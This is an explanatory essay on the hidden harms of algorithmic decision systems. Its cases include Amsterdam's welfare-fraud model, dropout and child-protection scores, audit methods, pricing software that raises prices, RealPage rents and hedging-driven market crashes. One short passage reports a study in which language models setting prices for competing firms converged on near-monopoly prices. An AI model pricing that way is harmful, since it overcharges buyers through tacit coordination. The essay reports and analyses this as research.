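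Amsterdam tried to build a fair algorithm, called Smart Check, to screen new welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out nationality, gender and age.

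The first version was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. They did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. In tests, this nearly eliminated the difference.

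In 2023 the city ran the new version on about 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000. Smart Check missed its target, so it fails the second test.

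One likely reason is that over half of the applications in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent. A cutoff that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants.

The reversal of the bias may have been partly due to chance. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 people, about 44 would be women and 36 would be men. Tossing a fair coin 80 times gives a split at least that uneven more than 40 percent of the time.

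In September 2025, *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch government's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, listed the model as out of use but still stated that it judged applications better than staff did. That claim dates from before the pilot, so anyone checking whether a target was met needs results from live use.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin and child protection in Colorado

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored middle-school students on their chance of finishing high school on time. Since schools record graduation, the label it predicted was very close to what the state cared about. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that nearly 97 percent of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of those rated high-risk.

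Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the scores helped students by comparing those just above and just below the high-risk cutoff. A high-risk rating raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never told schools exactly how to act on a score and did not systematically record what they did.

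The system therefore met a target of accurate prediction, but nobody has shown that it raised graduation rates, which was the goal. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have targeted help just as well by school and district, since five schools accounted for a tenth of all dropouts.

The scores may have caused two harms. They were more accurate for non-White students, and Perdomo and colleagues warn that this difference could have put White students ahead of equally at-risk non-White students. A former student quoted in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) objected that the ratings labelled children before giving them a chance. There is no good estimate of either harm, so the case fails the fourth test even if accuracy was the target.

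A child-protection score in Colorado has better evidence behind it. Child abuse often goes unrecorded, so the developers trained it to predict whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. When the authorities later placed one child and not another, the placed child has the higher score about 76 percent of the time.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested the score in a randomized trial with 4,681 children. Social workers deciding whether to investigate could see the score for some families but not for others. Grimon and Mills checked hospital records, which the score's developers had never had. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent without increasing the number of investigations. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

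Workers who had the score also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, with no clear increase in harm to those children, though only about 4 percent of the children in the trial were Black. As far as these records can show, the proxy worked and its side effects were neutral or beneficial. A fair reference population should include cases like this.

The workers didn't simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse alone. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) likewise found that a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, would have made more racially unequal decisions without its human users. Human review can correct a proxy's errors, as it did in these two counties, but the hospital's doctors corrected very little. The social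 workers may have corrected more because they discussed each family's current situation as a team, using information that the algorithm lacked.

### How to audit a score

The audit that Obermeyer and colleagues carried out can be adapted to most scores.

1. **Name the wanted quantity.** *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The auditor should also ask whether the program wants the people in greatest need or the people it can help most, since these may be different groups.
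2. **Find a better measure of it.** This should come from records that did not supply the original label, such as laboratory results for a cost score or hospital admissions for a child-protection score.
3. **Compare groups at equal scores.** If H is the better measure and R is the score, an unbiased score has the same average H for both groups at every value of R: E[H | R, group A] = E[H | R, group B]. Each group needs enough people for a meaningful comparison. In an audit of a score for intensive-care patients, Modenesi and colleagues couldn't compare Hispanic and White patients because too few hospitals had treated most of the Hispanic patients.
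4. **Retrain on the better measure.** The auditor should keep the people, inputs and method the same, so that any change in the results comes from the label.
5. **Compare again.** This requires data that the new model has not seen, and it should include groups that the repair was not meant to help. After Amsterdam's reweighting, for example, the gap between parents and other applicants grew. A final comparison in live use is needed to catch failures like the one in Amsterdam's pilot.

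Access to data is often the main obstacle. Rotterdam refused on privacy grounds to release its training data, and Lighthouse Reports got the data only because the city had accidentally left them in the code of a web page. Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. Other agencies could do the same if auditors trust them to report the results honestly.

### When the better label is also biased

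A count of chronic conditions includes only the conditions that doctors have diagnosed. If doctors have found only three of Ben's four, an algorithm trained on diagnoses will rank him below Anna and level with Carla. That is still better than the algorithm trained on cost, which ranked him below both. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) argues that some measurement bias is inevitable, and gives underdiagnosis among people with poor access to care as an example.

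If doctors missed more conditions in Black patients, the true gap in illness was larger than the measured one, so underdiagnosis probably doesn't explain the 2019 result. Laboratory results supported it too, although they also depend on who gets tested. An audit can't detect bias in the measure it treats as the truth, so an auditor should use several measures with different weaknesses.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can be biased even when it is trained on an unbiased label. For instance, if a model scores job applications, changing the applicant's name may change the model's internal summary of the application, and therefore the score.

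### When measures of fairness conflict

Auditors also have to choose what equal treatment means. Lighthouse Reports' figures for Amsterdam's first model show how much this choice matters:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were mistaken | 39.6% | 33.3% |

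Among applicants whose applications had nothing wrong, the model was more likely to flag those who were not Dutch, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes. Amsterdam chose to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread unjustified investigations evenly.

The measures conflict because the groups had different rates of applications labelled as worth investigating. The table implies rates of about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for the others. If p is this rate, t the share of such applications that the model catches, and d the share of flags that are mistaken, then

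share flagged among those with nothing wrong = p / (1 − p) × d / (1 − d) × t.

Suppose that, for both groups, the model caught 60 percent of the applications worth investigating and a third of its flags were wrong. Among applicants with nothing wrong, it would still flag about 27 percent of the Dutch and 45 percent of the non-Dutch.

When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, a model can't equalize all these measures of bias at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the tradeoff when it concludes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another.

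The rates of 47 and 60 percent also depend on the label, which city staff assigned and the city considered subjective. If staff were quicker to judge a non-Dutch applicant's paperwork suspicious, part of the difference between the groups comes from errors in the label. None of the four measures would reveal these errors, because all four are calculated as if the label were correct.

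## Estimating how much pricing software raises prices

Pricing software, like the scores used by hospitals and welfare offices, learns from records that its users helped create. A seller's records show its own past prices and sales, but often little about what competitors charged. Software trained on such records can raise prices well above the competitive level, even when its sales forecasts are accurate.

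### Two sellers whose models leave each other out

Suppose two sellers have no costs and each faces the demand

q = 10 − 2p + r,

where q is the quantity it sells, p is its own price and r is its rival's price. A seller that takes the rival's price as given earns most at p = (10 + r)/4. Both sellers can do this at once only if each charges 3.33. Each then sells 6.67 units and earns 22.2. A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price of 5, sell 5 units at each firm and earn 25 from each.

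Now suppose that neither seller's model includes the rival's price, and that the two prices have always moved together. Whenever a seller raised its price by 1, its rival did too, so sales fell by only 2 − 1 = 1. Each model therefore fits q = 10 − p, recommends a price of 5 and forecasts sales of 5 units. Both sellers charge 5 and sell 5 units, as forecast, which seems to confirm their models.

The model is wrong about what would happen if only one seller changed its price. A seller that cut its price to 3.75 while its rival stayed at 5 would sell 7.5 units and earn 28.1. The model forecasts sales of 6.25 and earnings of 23.4, so the software never recommends the cut.

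The error is smaller when the prices are more loosely linked. If the rival's price has moved by g on average for each change of 1 in the seller's own price, the model fits a slope of −2 + g. Prices then settle at 10/(3 − g), which is 3.33 when g is 0, 4 when it is 0.5, and 5 when it is 1.

In statistical terms, the rival's price is an omitted variable, but buyers bear the harm. As the price rises from 3.33 to 5, each seller's sales average 5.83 units, so buyers lose 1.67 × 5.83, or about 9.7, per seller. Each seller gains 2.8, so the harm ratio (buyers' loss divided by sellers' gain) is 3.5.

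Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show that the prices don't have to move together at the start. In their model, firms first try random prices independently. Each firm then repeatedly fits a demand curve to its own prices and sales and charges whatever price looks most profitable. If both firms' prices start too low, they rise together, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. If both start too high, they fall together, which has the same effect on the estimates and stops the fall too early.

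When the firms are identical and the early random changes are tiny, prices that start between the competitive and monopoly levels stay where they started, but prices that start below the competitive level rise to the monopoly level. In the two-seller example, firms that start at 4 stay at 4, but firms that start at 3 end up at 5. Baek and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations of a market equivalent to this example, with starting prices averaging just below the competitive level. Prices stayed near that level in about a quarter of the runs and came close to the monopoly price in the rest. Larger random changes at the start kept prices lower because they gave each firm better evidence about its own price.

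Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 apartments in the Boston area, using published estimates of renters' demand. Simulated rents rose above the competitive benchmark from most starting points. But they used actual rents as that benchmark and assumed that the software ignored rival apartments. The simulation therefore shows what such software could do, but not whether real software has already raised rents.

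### Learned punishment or too little exploration

No seller in these models reacts to its rival. In a better-known experiment from 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated two firms that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each price is after each combination of recent prices. The algorithms learned to charge high prices and to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices before raising them to the high level again. A firm that expects this punishment has a reason not to undercut its rival, even if it knows the true demand.

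Later researchers disputed whether such results were collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work showing that similar prices can arise because the algorithms explored too little to discover that a lower price would earn more. One way to tell the difference is to force one algorithm to cut its price and see whether it loses money overall. In the two-seller example, the cut would be profitable, so punishment isn't keeping prices high. Buyers pay 5 either way, but the cause matters because antitrust law generally requires an agreement and because the remedies differ. More experiments with prices could correct ignorance but would not remove a credible punishment.

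The algorithms in the 2020 study also needed about a million periods to learn, which is more than a century if prices change hourly. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a newer learning method in a similar market and got high prices within about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years at the same rate. In 36 percent of simulations, punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut could typically gain a firm only hundredths of a percent. So punishment can be real, but high prices often persisted without it. Both studies used two identical firms with steady demand, which makes coordination easier than in most real markets.

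Language models need much less time. Lee tested four models, each from its provider's cheapest tier, by having them set prices for four competing firms over 200 periods. When one model ran all four firms, the firms earned 79 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing with Claude, 72 percent with Gemini and 24 percent with DeepSeek. They earned none of it with GPT, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices.

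### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. Where two stations competed locally, their margins rose by about 28 percent after both adopted pricing software, but did not rise when only one did. The increase took a couple of years to develop.

Better forecasting alone doesn't explain this well, because it should also have helped a station that adopted the software by itself. The pattern fits both learned punishment and models that leave out the rival. The researchers had no direct record of which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some.

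The 28 percent increase is in the station's margin, not in the price at the pump. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre that sold for €1.40, its margin would rise by about 2.2 cents, or 1.6 percent of the price.

### What American renters pay

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations. Its products cover about 4.2 million US apartments. The main products are YieldStar, which it has since developed into AI Revenue Management, and LRO, which it bought from a competitor in 2017. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the recommended rents.

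Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, combined data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 with a hand-collected list of the management companies that used pricing software. Where more neighbouring buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Strong local demand doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have raised rents but filled apartments. Higher costs could explain both the higher rents and the empty apartments.

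To separate these explanations, they modelled renters' choices in ten cities and tested whether landlords' markups over cost better matched landlords maximizing their own profits or the joint profits of everyone using the same product. For 2009–2017, the markups fitted joint profit maximization better for both products. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products, and the test of full coordination after RealPage bought LRO was inconclusive.

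The difference between the two calculated markups averaged $25 per apartment per month in 2019. It would have been $53 if all of RealPage's customers had coordinated fully. At $25 a month, the total for 4.2 million apartments is $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a much higher estimate in December 2024. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* put the cost at $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent, and a total of $3.8 billion for 2023. The council assumed, without testing, that landlords using the same software coordinated.

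Its method appears in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024). The council took two figures from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. If one building raises its rent by 1 percent, demand for its apartments falls by 4.79 percent. If all apartment buildings do so, demand falls by 1.93 percent. For a product with a share s of the market, the council drew a straight line between the two:

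e = 4.79 − 2.86s.

The most profitable rent is then the landlord's cost multiplied by e/(e − 1). For a product with 20 percent of the market, e is 4.22 and the rent is 1.311 times cost. Without coordination, the rent would be 1.264 times cost, so coordination accounts for 3.6 percent of the rent.

The different years explain only part of the gap between $25 and $70. Even if rents had risen by 30 percent from 2019 to 2023, $25 would have become about $32. The council also let rents adjust fully to coordination, while Calder-Wang and Kim compared markups at the rents they observed.

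Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what each method implies about where departing tenants go. Coordination is profitable when a tenant who leaves one building moves to another in the group. In the 2026 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's model, 79 percent of departing tenants choose a rental outside the set of mostly large, professionally managed buildings it covers. If a fifth of the other 21 percent choose a building with the same software, the group keeps only about 4 percent of departing tenants. By a rough calculation, coordination would then raise the markup by about 1.3 percent of rent, compared with 3.6 percent by the council's formula. The formula is also sensitive to its inputs, and would give 6 percent with the elasticities from the 2026 version.

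Defenders of the software cite a third figure, a rent increase of about 1.5 percent. In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues attribute it to Calder-Wang and Kim's 2024 draft, so it is not an independent estimate. On a rent of about $1,670, a $25 increase would be 1.5 percent.

Doane and colleagues contrast this estimate with the 28 percent found at German petrol stations, but the apartment figure is a share of rent and the German figure is a share of margin. Calder-Wang and Kim's elasticities imply that 1.5 percent of rent is about 5 to 7 percent of a landlord's margin. The effect on apartments is still smaller, and Doane and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Average occupancy was 94.3 percent in February 2026, and a nearly full building can't take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent. Landlords therefore gain less from coordinating, although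 full buildings also let each landlord charge more without coordinating.

All three groups have ties that readers should know about. The council worked for an administration that was suing RealPage, though it said its analysis was independent of the lawsuit. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024). A real estate centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School supported Calder-Wang and Kim's work. Froeb and his co-author Tschantz have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, and Doane is affiliated with two economic consultancies.

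The $25 estimate is the best of the three because it comes from a test of landlords' behaviour and a detailed model of where renters go. It could still be too low because, like the White House figure, it leaves out rent increases by landlords who don't use the software but follow those who do.

### Lower rents in a recession

Both estimates also leave out a possible benefit. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with pricing software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it. Calder-Wang and Kim conclude that the software responded quickly to falling demand, while other landlords kept asking outdated rents. In the recovery, buildings with the software charged more and had more empty apartments.

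The software can therefore lower rents overall at one time and raise them at another. In Calder-Wang and Kim's calculations for Seattle, its users charged less overall in 2009, during the recession, when few landlords had it and coordination added little to rents. By 2019, coordination and faster adjustment were both raising rents. A harm ratio based only on the recession could be negative, because tenants benefited along with landlords.

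Doane and colleagues argue that better forecasts should lower rents more generally. A landlord who is unsure about future demand may leave an apartment empty, hoping to find a tenant who will pay more, and a good forecast weakens that motive. The recession fits this argument, but the higher vacancies in the recovery don't. Vacancies matter a lot for the harm ratio because a higher rent mostly moves money from tenants to landlords, while an apartment left empty for too long benefits neither.

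### The RealPage lawsuits

The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the department announced a settlement in November 2025. Rico (2025) reports in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software* that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. It agreed to train its software only on nonpublic data that are at least a year old. Doane and colleagues object that this restriction could raise rents, because a landlord who can see that rivals have empty apartments has a reason to undercut them.

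Renters brought a separate class action. The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359,925,000 and names landlords and management companies, who deny wrongdoing, as the settling defendants. The court did not decide who was right, but it approved the settlement, as Strupp (2026) reported that November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

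The fund comes to about $1 per apartment per month when spread over 4.2 million apartments and the 85 months that the settlements cover. That is poor evidence that the harm was small, because the amount also reflects the cost of a trial and the chance that the renters would have lost.

The states' case against RealPage continues. RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In October 2026, the Illinois Attorney General announced that a court had refused to dismiss the case (*Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*).

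### Were higher rents the purpose?

A harm counts as omitted only if it works through something outside both the target and the world model. Landlords buy the software to increase revenue, which is the rent tenants pay. Rent is therefore in both the target and the model, and a higher rent looks like the product working as intended. The Justice Department's allegations support this reading. In its complaint, it alleges that RealPage pushed landlords to accept recommendations automatically and made them give a business reason for each rejection.

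On the other hand, a landlord can want more revenue without wanting to stop competing. Neither seller in the two-seller example tried to collude, and the price of 5 came from an error in both models. RealPage says in its published explanation that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents. The cost to tenants also doesn't count against a recommendation, so it could be an omission of the third grade, a known harm that the decision-makers gave no weight.

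The answer depends largely on code that RealPage has not published. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that outsiders can't tell whether the software uses the demand facing each landlord or the combined demand facing all its users. If it uses the combined demand, coordination was part of the design and the case fails the third test. If it estimates each landlord's own demand incorrectly, the case is much closer to the two-seller example. Until someone with access to the code settles this, the rent estimates shouldn't go into an average of omitted harms.

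## Tracing market crashes to hedging and risk models

Some investment firms protect themselves by selling shares automatically as prices fall. The models behind this strategy usually assume that the firm's own sales don't affect the market price. That is nearly true for a single firm, but when many firms follow the same strategy, their sales lower the price further and trigger more sales.

### A rule that sells as prices fall

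Suppose a fund is worth 100 and its manager wants to keep it from ever falling below 80. The fund's cushion is the amount by which its value exceeds this floor, which is 20 at the start. The manager keeps three times the cushion in shares and the rest in cash, so the fund starts with 60 in shares and 40 in cash. If share prices fall by 10 percent, the shares are worth 54 and the whole fund 94. The cushion is now 14, so the fund may hold only 42 in shares and the manager must sell 12.

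This is a simple form of portfolio insurance. It protects the floor as long as the fund can keep selling as prices fall, because the shareholding shrinks towards zero along with the cushion. The floor fails only if prices drop by more than a third before the fund can sell. But if prices recover right after the sale of 12, the protection leaves the fund with about 98.7 instead of 100.

A fund with $100 million would have to sell $12 million of shares after the 10 percent fall. New York Stock Exchange shares and S&P 500 futures together traded about $20.6 billion a day in the month before the October 1987 crash, according to figures in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023). The sale would be 0.06 percent of that, so the fund could safely ignore its own effect on the price.

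### The sales due in October 1987

By then, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, estimated, portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. After a 10 percent fall, the simplified rule sells 12 of an original 60, or a fifth, and the commission gives a similar figure for a typical insurer's model. A fifth of the insured shares was worth $12 billion to $18 billion. The exchange's specialists, the dealers responsible for keeping trading orderly, could buy at most about $3 billion.

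Share prices fell by about 10 percent between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, after bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers. The commission estimated that insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday's close but had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining shares. Other traders could see that the insurers had fallen behind, and some sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

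On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 percent. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and insurers as a group sold futures equivalent to another $4 billion. Those futures sales made up more than 40 percent of futures trading, excluding trades by the market's own dealers. The Brady Commission still calls the insurers' sales a small fraction of what their models required, which it estimates at $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode.

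The commission concluded that the news started the decline and that selling by insurers, a few mutual funds and the traders who anticipated them turned it into a crash. Tuesday's events provide some support for this. When the futures exchange suspended trading at 12:15 p.m., most insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. It lost almost 100 points in the half hour after futures trading resumed. But the suspension also removed a cheaper alternative to buying shares, so the insurers' absence wasn't the only reason for the rebound.

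Portfolio insurance may also have raised share prices before the crash. The commission found that pension funds with insurance typically bought more shares, because they thought they could sell quickly if prices fell.

### Did the insurers' sales cause the crash?

The main objection is that the sales were too small to have caused the crash. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that portfolio insurers sold only 0.2 percent of the US stock market's value on 19 October. Economists commonly assumed that selling 1 percent of a company's shares would lower their price by at most 1 percent. On that assumption, the insurers' sales should hardly have moved the market.

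Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that this assumption badly underestimates the effect of selling the whole market. They count time by trading activity rather than by the clock, and estimate that activity in the whole stock market runs about 225 times as fast as in a less liquid individual stock. Selling 5 percent of a day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5 percent of a stock's daily volume every day for 225 days. They fitted their formula to about 400,000 orders for individual US stocks from 2001 to 2005 and applied it to five crashes.

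| Event | Sales as a share of normal daily trading | Actual fall | Conventional estimate | Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of October 1929 | 265% | 25% | 1.4% | 46% |
| Crash of October 1987 | 67% | 32% | 0.6% | 17% |
| George Soros's sales, 22 October 1987 | 2.3% | 22% | 0.01% | 6.3% |
| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 28% | 9.4% | 0.4% | 10.8% |
| Flash crash of May 2010 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.03% | 0.6% |

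For 1987 they use insurers' sales of $13.75 billion over four days. Their estimate of 17 percent is about half of the actual fall.

The two estimates imply very different amounts of feedback. Under the simplified rule, each 1 percent fall in prices requires the sale of 2 percent of the insured shares, or $1.2 billion if the total is $60 billion. By the conventional estimate, this sale lowers prices by another 0.05 percent, and the selling soon dies out. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate, it lowers prices by about 1.5 percent, more than the original fall. Each round of selling would then cause a larger one until the insured holdings had shrunk to about $40 billion. Real insurers sold more slowly than their models required, so the actual feedback was probably weaker.

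The 17 percent is best treated as rough, because the formula in the table gives nearly twice the actual fall in 1929 and only about an eighth of the fall in 2010. All five events were crashes, so the comparison can't show how often sales of this size happen without a crash. Kyle had worked on the Brady Commission's staff, and Leland and Rubinstein had an interest in defending the strategy.

Other countries' markets are better evidence that portfolio insurance did not cause the whole crash. It was mainly an American business, but Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20 percent. The US fall was the fifth smallest in local currency. Countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller falls, although 23 countries are too few to separate its effect from other differences between them.

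The US decline could have spread abroad, since investors elsewhere watched New York closely. But several Asian markets fell sharply on 19 October before New York opened, and most markets outside North America kept falling until the end of the month. The insurers' sales probably made the American fall faster and deeper, but it is much less likely that they were necessary for a crash to happen.

### Most insured funds stayed above their floors

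Portfolio insurance relies on low trading costs and on prices that move gradually enough for a fund to sell on the way down, and the crash broke both conditions. *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (Rubinstein, 1988) nevertheless reports that most programmes did not breach their minimum returns, though many did worse than expected.

The simplified rule shows how both could be true. S&P 500 futures fell by 29 percent on Monday. A fund that began the day with 60 in shares and 40 in cash, and couldn't sell anything, would have ended it with 82.6, still above its floor of 80. A fund that held five times its cushion in shares would have had all 100 in shares and ended with 71, below the floor. Rubinstein likewise thought cautious programmes had probably done better than aggressive ones.

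The case mostly passes the test that the intervention met its target, because most funds kept to their minimum returns. The omission belongs to the second grade. Before the crash, market participants had discussed whether insurers' sales might cause a meltdown, but many dismissed the idea because they believed buyers would readily absorb the shares.

### How a limit on risk can force sales

Banks and funds can also be forced to sell by a limit on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 100. If daily returns follow a bell curve, then

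value at risk = 2.33 × daily volatility × size of the position,

where volatility is the standard deviation of daily returns. With a limit of $10 million and a volatility of 1 percent, a bank can hold about $429 million of shares. If volatility rises to 1.5 percent, it can hold only $286 million. It must sell a third of its shares, even if it has not lost any money.

This rule works well for one bank because it reduces the bank's exposure when markets become dangerous. But if many banks estimate volatility from the same recent prices, they will all sell at about the same time. Their sales make prices more volatile, which tightens the limit again. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) simulated a market where many traders used such limits. The limits made prices lower and more volatile, and prices took longer to recover from a fall.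 The simulation shows that this mechanism can be strong, but not how often it causes trouble in real markets.

In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010) call risk that traders create by reacting to risk "endogenous". They describe the level at which a market settles as a fixed point, where the risk that traders perceive matches the risk their trading produces. For example, let

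actual volatility = a + b × perceived volatility,

where a comes from news and b measures how much traders' reactions add. When the two volatilities match, both equal a / (1 − b). With a at 0.6 percent and b at 0.4, volatility settles at 1 percent. If news raises a to 0.9 percent, volatility settles at 1.5 percent, so a rise of 0.3 points in a becomes a rise of 0.5. A risk model that treats volatility as a property of the outside world misses the extra 0.2.

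### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models suffered record losses. These funds bought shares that their models rated highly and bet against those rated low, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's finance chief describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, nobody would expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe, so the risk estimates must have been wrong.

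Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suspect that a large fund or trading desk had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to meet a demand for cash or reduce its risk. It would have sold the highly rated shares and bought back the others, which moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then had to cut their own positions. In a later version of the study, they date the main sell-off to 6 August, between the opening of the market and 1 p.m.

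A simulated version of a typical strategy, with $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, lost about 25 percent from Tuesday to Thursday and gained about 24 percent on Friday. An investor who started with $100 and held on would have had about $93 by the end of the week. If a risk limit had forced the investor to sell on Thursday, they would have missed Friday's gain and been left with about $75.

The explanation fits the sudden losses and the rebound, but it is still a hypothesis, because Khandani and Lo inferred the forced sale from share prices and fund returns without seeing the funds' positions. The case is also weak evidence about the side effects of meeting a target, since the funds that lost heavily had missed their targets.

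### The UK pension crisis of September 2022

Researchers had much better data on the next case. Many British employers have promised their workers fixed pensions decades ahead, and the present cost of those promises depends on interest rates. A promise to pay £100 in today's money in 40 years costs about £68 now if inflation is 2 percent and the interest rate is 3 percent. If the rate falls to 2 percent, the cost rises to £100. Pension schemes hedged against falling rates by investing in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed to buy gilts (UK government bonds). Gilts gain value when interest rates fall, which offsets the higher cost of the pensions.

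Because the funds had borrowed, they had to sell gilts when rates rose. Suppose an LDI fund has £100 of gilts and £50 of debt, so its assets are twice its capital. If gilts fall by 20 percent, it has £80 of gilts and only £30 of capital. To bring its assets back to twice its capital, it must sell £20 of gilts, a quarter of what it has left. As with portfolio insurance, this works for one fund as long as others aren't selling too.

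On 23 September 2022, the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The interest rate on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in four days. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote that reports from fund managers implied at least £50 billion of further sales in a short time. Normal trading in those gilts was about £12 billion a day. On 28 September the Bank began buying gilts, and the 30-year rate fell by more than a percentage point that day, according to Professional Pensions' *Bank of England says lessons must be learned from LDI crisis*.

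In *Fire sales of safe assets*, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) used transaction records available to the Bank to estimate how much of the fall came from forced selling. LDI funds sold £25.3 billion of gilts in the five weeks after the announcement, 30 percent of it before the Bank stepped in. To separate the effect of these sales from the effect of the government's plans, the researchers compared gilts that matured at similar times and traded in the same hour, but differed in the share LDI funds held at the start of September. These gilts should have reacted similarly to the news, and their prices did move together before the announcement.

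At the worst point, the gilts that LDI funds held most heavily were 6.87 percent cheaper than the others. The gap had disappeared by the end of October, which suggests that forced selling caused it rather than a lasting difference in value. Pinter and colleagues calculate that the sales caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilts. This estimate is less certain than the 6.87 percent because it is a rough calculation for the whole market. But the 6.87 percent gap could understate the harm, since forced sales probably lowered the prices of the other gilts too.

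The hedge itself worked. Pension schemes became better funded on paper because the cost of their promises fell by more than the value of their assets. They also owned enough other assets to cover the funds' debts. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a scheme that has £100 and puts £30 of it into a fund, which borrows £120 to buy £150 of gilts. A 20 percent fall in gilt prices wipes out the fund's capital, although the scheme still has £70 elsewhere. Moving that money could require approval from the scheme's trustees, and the fund might have to sell gilts before it arrived.

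Funds that served several pension schemes had the greatest difficulty, because all the schemes had to send money. The share of their gilts that these funds sold was about 13 percentage points higher than for funds with a single investor. British life insurers had similar assets and debts but were under much less stress, because they kept their debts on their own balance sheets. This suggests that the amount of borrowing mattered less than how quickly money could reach the borrower.

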